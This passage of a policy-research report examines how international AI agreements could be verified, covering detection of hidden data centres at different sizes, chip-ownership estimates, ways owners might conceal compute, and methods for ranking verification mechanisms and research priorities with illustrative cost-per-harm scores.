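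Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw roughly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using customs data to track key components, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests searching financial records for chip rentals and hiring. The 2026 paper also proposes secure channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and sting operations to catch chip owners willing to supply a covert project. It still predicts that secret AI research will be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

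### What changes at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure such as the size of a facility, at which a policy stops working. To find this point for hidden data centres, they considered four sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | If the owner does not hide the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
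| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but might escape |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Might well escape |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive outside | Nothing distinctive outside |

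A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can stand out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Electricity records are less conclusive at this size because somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can also draw that much around the clock.

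Data centres become hard to identify in satellite images when they have only about 1,000 chips. Their air-cooled chillers are long boxes like those on hotels and supermarkets, and their steady 1 MW load could belong to a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. At 100 chips, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but these still show only an ordinary exterior, and a state can close its airspace. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might reveal their existence.

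Sensors that pick up vibration from compressors and fans might reveal an underground site, but someone has to put them nearby, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection of undeclared data centres will fail before the other two tasks in their scheme, monitoring known facilities and keeping new chips within them. Inspectors can monitor chips in a known building one by one, however low the threshold, and nearly all new AI chips pass through a handful of factories.

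### How good is the evidence for 10 MW?

The boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, depends heavily on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier for finding data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller sites, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four misses in a row don't prove that the classifier always fails on small sites, because a classifier that finds 53% of them would still miss four in a row about 5% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size below which this classifier fails could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A search also needs a low false-alarm rate. If a classifier wrongly flags one building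 in 1,000, a search of a million buildings produces 1,000 false leads.

Clymer's 10 MW figure could also be too optimistic. Epoch AI says Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious external cooling fans but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. It also warns that its search may miss sites below 100 MW, ten times Clymer's figure.

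The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), agrees with the figure of 10,000. It says intelligence services can probably find sites of that size, and that locating large data centres could take only days or weeks. For smaller ones, it relies on domestic authorities with legal powers to investigate.

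Open-source researchers have quickly become better at finding data centres. In the 2025 data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch AI had located the facilities housing 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026, it estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Its *AI data centers* page also lists a November 2026 study of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, so open-source methods work in China at least some of the time.

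The other 54% isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States. But a verifier has to show that nothing important is missing, and an estimate that could be anywhere from 30% to 79% is of little use for that.

### What chip ownership data can show

A verifier could also trace who has the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace many of these too, leaving about a million. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

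Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data explains that it estimated total sales, mostly from chipmakers' revenue, and divided them among buyers using company statements, spending figures and analysts' estimates. It did not follow individual chips, so "traced" is too strong a word. The 20.2 million also seems to be a number of H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total.

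These estimates are too uncertain to support a limit of a million. Epoch AI's range for Google's own chips runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and that gap of 1.4 million for one well-known owner is larger than the supposed hidden stock. Its range for chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is 300,000 to 1.6 million. The limit also assumes that known owners aren't hiding anything, but a government could order one of its large companies to move chips to a secret site. Inspectors can use ownership data to help decide whom to question, but not to confirm that every chip is accounted for.

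### When the owner hides the site

A determined owner can remove many of these signals. A site that generates its own electricity doesn't appear in a power company's records, although its generators may be visible. Epoch AI used images of gas turbines as evidence of the power capacity of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater would require 150–200 MW and 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. At a depth of 35 metres, the current would usually disperse enough heat that the surface warmed by less than its natural variation. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but only within about 5–20 km, which would often mean placing them in the suspect's territorial waters. Ships, wind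 farms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequency.

Building such a site would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables a large cluster needs. Satellites can track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the pods. Repairs are another problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every half hour. The owner would need either a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship.

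Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheat would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Deliveries and staff would surprise nobody at a factory. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers small groups of chips, which it calls "islands", hidden inside industrial sites. An island of 2,048 H100s would draw about 2.5 MW, less than 2% of what a 150 MW factory uses.

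Combining detection methods helps less when the owner can defeat several of them with one decision. Suppose satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers each have an independent 50% chance of revealing a site, which gives a combined chance of 87.5%. If the owner puts the chips in a large factory, the images and electricity records look like those of an ordinary factory, and only the whistleblowers' 50% chance remains. If the owner instead uses a closed military base, and this has a 50% chance of defeating all three methods at once, the combined chance is 0.5 × 87.5%, or about 44%. This is lower than the 50% chance from a single method that the owner couldn't interfere with.

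Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent. That assumption is reasonable if a data centre's owner hasn't thought about detection, but less reasonable if the owner chooses a disguise to defeat both.

An agreement can also restrict concealment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that states could promise not to interfere with each other's satellite surveillance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their nuclear arms treaties. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities. A state that refused such terms would attract suspicion.

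### Why the size that matters is falling

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10,000 H100s today, drawing about 10 MW. If better algorithms halve the computation needed each year, 1,250 H100s would be enough after three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt also improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the newest chips could by then do the same work with about 0.3 MW. The project would have shrunk from a site that satellites can probably find to one that looks like any other small commercial building.

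Distributed training could reduce the size of each site further. Normally, the chips in a training run exchange updates after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually share a building. In low-communication methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 200 gigabytes of updates to send. If a step takes ten seconds, sending them every 100 steps instead of after every step reduces the required speed from 160 gigabits a second to 1.6 gigabits a second, which a commercial fibre line can carry.

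Ansari cites research that achieved a reduction of this size, and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It is unclear how well these methods can keep up with the leading models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which simulates training across multiple sites, argues that requiring owners to register their clusters would make this kind of evasion much harder to carry out and easier to detect.

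The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. A cluster of that size is about 600 times smaller than the smallest sites that satellites can reliably find, so the threshold has to be enforced mainly through sales records, registration and police powers.

Splitting a run also creates more sites for inspectors to find. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* considers islands of 16 to 2,048 chips and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP completed within two years. With accelerators of H100 speed at 40% utilisation, the run needs about 40,000 chips, which would fill 20 islands of 2,048 or 2,500 islands of 16. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 buildings could hide a large island and 5 million could hide a small one. Inspectors choosing buildings at random would need about 2,800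 visits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one large island, and about 6,000 for a small one. In this example, the prover has to run 125 times as many sites to roughly double the inspectors' work, and each extra site needs people who might reveal it.

### Is detection the best place for research?

Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden capacity will determine whether verification succeeds. But they warn against concentrating research on it, because progress may be easier on the other two tasks. This seems right for the smallest sites, since a better satellite won't help if a container holding 100 chips looks the same as any other air-conditioned container.

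Chip tracking also makes detection easier, because if every new chip goes to a monitored facility, inspectors only have to find the chips that were hidden when the agreement began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of looking for data centres, partly because about 500 data centres already have enough power to house a worrying cluster.

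Tracking can't solve the problem of chips that are already hidden, and delaying it makes that problem worse. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, so each year without tracking could add a lot to the hidden stock. Better algorithms would also let owners do more with the chips they have already hidden.

Researchers could cheaply repeat Clymer's test with many more sites between 1 and 10 MW, including some that their owners had disguised. The results would show whether satellite detection fails at 10 MW or still works down to 4 MW, and how much disguising a site changes that limit.

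## What should a prioritisation framework rank, and by what criteria?

A funder who can afford only one project might repeat the satellite test on smaller sites, develop a sealed monitoring device, or help a government hire inspectors. Several published lists of priorities could help with this choice, but they often rank very different kinds of things together. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) bases its ranking on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society. Its top ten include a government policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, a tamper-resistant module for storing model weights, and research on AI that writes more secure code. A government department, a hardware company and a grant-maker would each need a different part of this list.

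### Threats, mechanisms and research problems

It is clearer to rank threats, mechanisms and research problems separately, because each ranking informs a different decision:

| Item | Decision | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Which dangers deserve the most effort | Likelihood, harm, and the chance of noticing in time | A state secretly trains a forbidden model |
| Mechanism | What to build, buy or require by law | Harm averted, cost, lead time, and robustness across adversaries | Location checks on exported chips |
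| Research problem | Where extra money or staff would help most | Value of a solution, chance of finding one, cost, and neglectedness | Whether a sealed enclosure can resist a state |

Detectability is the easiest of these criteria to misuse. Some engineers multiply scores for severity, frequency and detectability to get a single risk number. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that a hazard doesn't become less severe because we can detect it. Detection reduces harm only if someone can act on it in time. The chance of noticing a hidden data centre also depends on its size, since detection fails below a certain size.

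Robustness matters when a government doesn't know which adversary it will face. A mechanism that works moderately well against both smugglers and states may be a better choice than one that is excellent against smugglers but useless against states.

A problem is neglected when few people are working on it. Neglect is a reason to expect that some easy progress remains, but it isn't a benefit in itself, because researchers may be avoiding a problem they think is hopeless.

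The Shostack + Friends Blog advises analysts ranking threats to ask who suffers the harm. Much academic work on language model security deals with model theft, a priority for the companies that make the models, but the blog suggests that a model helping someone plan a mass shooting may matter more.

### What the existing rankings measure

Some rankings cover only threats. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave each of 24 AI risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. These estimates could help a government decide how much to spend on AI risks in total, but categories such as "weapons & cyberattacks" are too broad to help it choose between a chip registry and a power meter.

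**Chaver's shortlist.** Abbey Chaver works for Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, recommends five problems to people with security skills:

- keeping models confidential and intact
- controlling who can use AI, to prevent misuse
- verifying how people use compute
- using the work of untrusted AI systems safely
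- preventing, detecting and responding to AI systems that run without permission

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have made significant contributions to these problems, the equivalent of 40–60 people working full time. About 20–30 of them have worked on verifying compute. By comparison, Chaver counts 150–200 people working to secure critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks.

Chaver acknowledges that the case for the shortlist rests mostly on neglectedness, and calls the investigation "relatively shallow". If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on a problem, one more person among *n* adds about 1/*n*. Chaver estimates that 1–5 people work on AI systems running without permission. If three people work on that problem and 25 on verifying compute, an extra person would add about eight times as much to the smaller group. Across Chaver's ranges for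 the headcounts, that multiple could be anywhere from 4 to 30. The comparison also assumes that the two problems are equally important and equally solvable, which the headcounts don't show.

The choice of categories also affects the contributor counts. Chaver puts flexHEGs under controlling access, which has only 2–10 contributors, but they could also verify how someone used a chip. They would look much less neglected if they were listed under verification.

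The shortlist is more useful for identifying what is holding the work back. Chaver thinks policy researchers have produced many proposals that no technical organisation is developing, and that the main shortage is of experienced security and AI infrastructure engineers. A framework that counts only dollars would miss this shortage. If two projects each cost $10 million, but one needs 20 of the few hundred specialists in hardware security and the other needs two, the first takes ten times as many specialists away from other work.

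Ansari rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as a prototype or product. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. "Speculative" mechanisms are ideas without a clear way to build them. Ansari then judges how well each mechanism fits domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty, and self-regulation by industry.

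Domestic regulators are in the best position because they can already use cloud companies' records and power to refuse customers, and will be able to use customer identity checks fairly soon. Industry can adopt some of the same measures voluntarily, but not ones that require new hardware or cooperation across many firms. Agreements between two states rely more on location tracking, remote attestation and export controls. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least ready.

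That conclusion is only partly right. Four of the six core mechanisms in Ansari's treaty scheme require R&D: on-chip meters, proofs of training, flexHEGs and hardware off-switches. The other two are physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain. Inspectors could start work now, and governments already restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment.

The four immature mechanisms mostly reveal or limit what chips compute, while the two available ones help establish how many chips exist and where they are. A treaty that capped the number of chips in each country could therefore be verifiable years before one that capped the size of training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

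The ratings come from Ansari's reading of published work, not from a panel of experts. They leave out costs and which governments and companies would support each mechanism, so a mechanism rated "currently deployable" could still be a poor use of money.

Gekker and colleagues ranked priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and the two rankings differ greatly. The deterrence policy ranks first for importance, but a shared library of AI security guidance ranks first for cost-effectiveness. Hardware that protects models while they run is fourth for importance and the module for storing weights is eighth, yet neither is among the six most cost-effective priorities. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

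Some of the people behind this ranking could profit from it, because Irregular sells red-teaming, in which hired attackers test a system, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The conflict of interest doesn't make the ranking wrong, but a funder should want to see it repeated by people with no financial interest in the result.

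*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) calculates the "promise" of a research area by multiplying its average importance rating by its average tractability rating. Fifty-three experts rated areas from a list of 105 on a five-point scale for each criterion. The importance scale measured whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability scale measured whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress.

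The experts rated supply-chain integrity and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, as highly important but not tractable on that budget. Much of the hardware work in compute security therefore scores badly on promise. These scores depend heavily on how promise is defined, and the same experts might rank the areas very differently for a funder with $100 million and ten years. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, longer programmes for these areas.

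### Harm averted per dollar

A simple formula can combine most of the criteria for a mechanism:

value per dollar = (expected harm without the mechanism − expected harm with it) / cost

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state will secretly train a forbidden model in the next eight years, and that this would do $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion. A mechanism that costs $1 billion and reduces the chance to 15% averts $25 billion of expected harm, or $25 for each dollar spent.

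Lead time reduces the benefit. If the mechanism takes six years to install and the danger is spread evenly over the eight years, it works for only a quarter of that period, so each dollar averts $6.25.

To rank a research problem, we also need its chance of success. Suppose a $20 million project has a 10% chance of making this mechanism possible, and nobody could build it otherwise. The mechanism averts $6.25 billion in losses and costs $1 billion, for a net value of $5.25 billion. A 10% chance of that is worth $525 million, or about $26 for each dollar of research. Research with a low chance of success can therefore be a good investment, even if the mechanism would arrive late.

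Neglectedness doesn't need its own term in the formula. If few people have worked on a problem, one more project may be more likely to succeed, and a separate bonus for neglectedness would count that advantage twice.

### When safeguards depend on one another

The formula treats each mechanism as a separate purchase, but safeguards often work only in combination. A location check, for example, needs a secret key that stays in the chip, timing servers that nobody has tampered with, and a register that says where the chip should be. Suppose these hold with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. If they are independent, the chance that the whole check works is:

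0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.342, or 34%

Raising the second probability from 0.9 to 0.99 would nearly eliminate timing server failures but bring the overall chance to only 38%. Even perfect keys and servers could not bring it above 40% without a better register. Raising the third probability from 0.4 to 0.6 would bring the overall chance to 51%, although the register would still be mediocre. Improving the register therefore adds five times as much to the overall chance as improving the servers, and is the better purchase unless it costs more than five times as much.

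In general, raising one safeguard's probability of working by *d* raises the whole system's by *d* multiplied by the probabilities of all the others. The weakest safeguard therefore gives the largest return for each percentage point. It may also be the hardest to improve, so the effort required still matters.

The 34% figure depends on the failures being independent. The whole check works 40% of the time if the failures overlap as much as possible, and 25% of the time if they overlap as little as possible. The register is the weakest part in every case.

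A worse problem arises when two necessary parts are missing and both have a probability of zero. Building either one alone achieves nothing, so a ranking of individual projects puts both at the bottom, even if the pair would be extremely valuable. Power meters and re-runs of declared work are close to this case, since each leaves a gap that the other has to fill. A framework should therefore rank such a pair as one item.

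When safeguards can replace each other, adding up their separate scores causes the opposite error and exaggerates their combined value. If two independent checks would each catch 80% of violations, the first adds 80 percentage points and the second adds only 16, because it mostly catches what the first has already caught. The second may still be worth adding. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during chip manufacture, and it recommends several layers.

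### How long hardware takes

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading chip firms could develop secure governance features in 18 months to four years. Many of the functions already exist in commercial chips, and the main difficulty is making them resist tampering. Ansari, citing the same research, allows about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years.

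Ansari compares this with how long chip manufacturing will remain concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on such features. That period ends in about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic case and about 2036 in the optimistic one. Work that began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Only the fastest programme would be ready in time in the pessimistic case, but even the slowest would have about two years to spare in the optimistic one. Both end dates are rough guesses, so they are better evidence for starting soon than for giving up if work starts late.

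Four years of deployment would also leave a gap. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and all new chips had the feature, older chips would make up only a sixteenth of capacity after four years. But several million of these unprotected chips would still exist, too many to ignore under a treaty for which 1,000 hidden accelerators are a concern.

Lead times also depend on the adversary. CNAS proposes starting with firmware updates on exported chips, then making the hardware tamper-evident for places that inspectors can visit, and eventually developing tamper-proof chips. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that the firmware version would take months and suggests cutting CNAS's estimates for ideal solutions by about a year, though it describes this as quite uncertain.

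*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which assumes that the adversary is a powerful state, gives these estimates:

| Mechanism | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count and identify chips | Under 1 year |
| Ping-based location checks | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years |
| A flexHEG fitted around existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, and about 1 more to produce and install |

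Nvidia's location software confirms that a simple version can arrive quickly, but nobody has shown that it could resist a state.

The order in which to start projects can therefore differ from their order of importance. A registry may be more valuable this year than a sealed enclosure, but a government could still build the registry next year. If it puts off the enclosure until it needs one, it may have to wait several years. CNAS also points out that governments could have the features installed in chips without using them immediately, so that they could respond faster to a later crisis.

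### Six mechanisms ranked for two adversaries

This example applies the formula to a smuggling ring and a rival state. The smugglers want to divert some of a million exported chips. The state has declared a cluster of 100,000 accelerators under a treaty and wants to train a forbidden model in secret. The state could mount operations at the top two levels of RAND's scale, far beyond the ring's abilities.

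**The scores are illustrative** because most of the inputs are invented. The lead times follow published estimates where these exist, and the cost of location checks is near the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range for eight years. "Harm averted" is the share of expected harm that a mechanism would prevent once in use. The score is the share averted over the whole eight years, allowing for the delay before the mechanism is in use, per $100 million. For location checks against smugglers, this is 40 × 7/8, or 35.

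Against the smuggling ring:

| Mechanism | Harm averted | Delay | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location checks | 40% | 1 year | $100m | 35 |
| Chip registry | 20% | 1 year | $100m | 18 |
| Random physical inspections | 50% | 1 year | $400m | 11 |
| Whistleblower programme and interviews | 10% | 1 year | $100m | 9 |
| Tamper-evident monitoring devices | 40% | 6 years | $1,000m | 1 |
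| Re-runs of declared work | 0% | 3 years | $200m | 0 |

Against the rival state:

| Mechanism | Harm averted | Delay | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programme and interviews | 15% | 1 year | $100m | 13 |
| Random physical inspections | 20% | 1 year | $200m | 9 |
| Re-runs of declared work | 20% | 3 years | $200m | 6 |
| Chip registry | 5% | 1 year | $100m | 4 |
| Tamper-evident monitoring devices | 50% | 6 years | $300m | 4 |
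| Ping-based location checks | 2% | 4 years | $100m | 1 |

Location checks rank first against smugglers, who have to move the chips, and CSET's cost simulation supports ranking them above inspections there. They rank last against the state, whose chips are already where the verifier expects them. Re-runs rank last against smugglers, who make no claims about computation to check, but third against the state, which does make such claims. Inspections rank third against smugglers and second against the state, so they are a sensible choice for a government that is unsure which adversary it faces.

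The monitoring devices' rank as a defence against the state depends mostly on their lead time. If engineers could fit them around existing chips in three years, their score would rise from 4 to 10 and they would move to second place. At five years they would tie with re-runs, and at eight they would score zero. Published estimates span nearly all of this range, so a funder could learn a lot by paying for a prototype and timing how long it takes to build.

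The whistleblower programme's rank is also fragile. If the programme averted 5% of the harm instead of 15%, its score would drop to 4, below inspections and re-runs. The last-place rank of location checks against the state is much more robust, because they would have to be about four times as effective to match the registry.

The tables also score each mechanism as if nobody had bought the others, so the shares of harm averted in the smuggling table add up to an impossible 160%. Location checks also need the registry, so their score of 35 applies only if the government already has one. If the two together averted 45% of the harm for $200 million, the pair would score about 20, still ahead of inspections. The government should recalculate the remaining scores after each purchase.

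### What goes wrong with scoring

Many organisations would replace these numbers with a risk matrix, a grid in which analysts rate each risk's frequency and severity, for example as low, medium or high, and read off a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than about 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

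Krisper repeats an example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both probably get the top rating for frequency, but the one-ounce leak is rated negligible in severity and so gets the lower priority. Yet it spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

Cox warns that risk matrices can be worse than choosing at random when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Compute security may well fit this pattern. Smugglers move chips often, and each shipment does limited damage, whereas a state might break a treaty only once, with enormous consequences.

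Giving the ratings numbers doesn't solve the problem, because multiplying two ratings has no clear meaning. A 4 is higher than a 2, but not necessarily twice as high. The promise scores in O'Brien and colleagues' survey have this weakness, and they also rest on very small samples. The top research area scored 21.25, based on three ratings of its importance and four of its tractability. If one of the three experts had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree" on importance, the score would have been 19.83, and the area would have dropped to third. The researchers also recruited mainly by inviting people who had published in each area, and asked them to rate only areas in which they had expertise, so many may have been rating their own work. O'Brien and colleagues say the results should be read only as a rough guide.

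Krisper recommends estimating real quantities, such as dollars or events per year, with a range for each, and then testing which inputs change the result. Someone who disagrees can replace "50% of harm averted" with another figure and see what changes, which is much harder to do with a rating like "high". Real units don't make a guess accurate, though. The example above uses them, and its scores are no better than the invented numbers behind them.

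A sensitivity test also helps analysts decide what to study next. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out that information has no value if it can't change a decision. In the example, a better estimate of the monitoring devices' lead time could move them from joint fourth to second, but a modest improvement in the estimate for location checks against a state would not change the ranking.

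### Attackers who respond to the ranking

An attacker, unlike a storm, may study the defences before choosing where to strike. Brown and Cox imagine a terrorist choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting each toll to 200,000.

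A conventional analysis predicts that the terrorist will choose plan B, so the defender protects only against that. But suppose the terrorist can first find out whether plan B would work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the terrorist switches to plan A. Protecting only against plan B saves an expected 540,000 lives, and protecting against both plans saves 576,000.

The better choice depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may not know. On the same figures, if the terrorist can learn nothing, protecting only against B leaves 60,000 expected deaths and protecting against both plans leaves 120,000. If the terrorist can investigate B, protecting only against B leaves 180,000 and protecting against both leaves 144,000. Brown and Cox suggest choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad, which across these two cases means protecting against both plans.

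Barry Ezell, one of the researchers Brown and Cox criticised, replied that they had repackaged limitations he had already described. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), they answered that he hadn't dealt with their examples. Terrorism analysts have still not settled on a method. *Danger Zone*, an overview of terrorism risk assessment, finds existing approaches fragmented in theory and practice.

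The same problem affects compute security. If location checks make smuggling harder, a banned company may rent chips abroad instead, and a score based on today's smuggling would then overstate the harm the checks prevent. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had less access to advanced chips but released a strong model by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. The paper recommends combining compute thresholds, limits on how people can use AI models, and checks on who gets access through the cloud.

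Such layers help if an attacker has to defeat all of them, but not if they leave another route undefended. Before funding a mechanism, a government could ask a separate team to plan the adversary's next move, assuming the mechanism works perfectly. The mechanism's score should count only the harm it would still prevent after that move.

### When stronger security causes harm

A mechanism can also create new dangers, and the formula should subtract their expected harm from the harm averted. Suppose an off-switch for AI chips averts 30 units of expected harm, but has a 5% chance of misuse that would do 400 units of harm. The expected harm from misuse is 20 units, leaving a net benefit of 10. If the chance of misuse is above 7.5%, the off-switch creates more expected harm than it averts.

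The most obvious danger is concentration of power. Whoever controls an off-switch could use it against a rival. Ansari also warns that leading AI companies might influence the rules to keep out smaller competitors, and that a repressive government could misuse a chip registry.

Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that uses the verification devices. These safeguards have drawbacks. For example, requiring five governments to agree before anyone can shut down a cluster makes misuse less likely, but also makes a quick response to a real violation less likely. A framework could compare versions requiring one, three and five approvals as separate mechanisms.

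Stronger security might also provoke an attack. Chaver mentions the risk of a pre-emptive strike but doesn't explain how it might arise. A state that can steal its rival's models may expect to keep up. If theft becomes impossible, that state may see sabotage or bombing as the only way to avoid falling permanently behind. The likelihood of this is very hard to estimate, and weak security has dangers too, since criminals could also steal the models.

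Verification, by contrast, could make a pre-emptive attack less likely. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't tell whether others are doing the same. A rival that can check on a competitor's most powerful projects has less reason to assume the worst and strike first. A government worried about pre-emption might therefore fund verification as well as protection against theft, even if protection alone would avert more harm per dollar.
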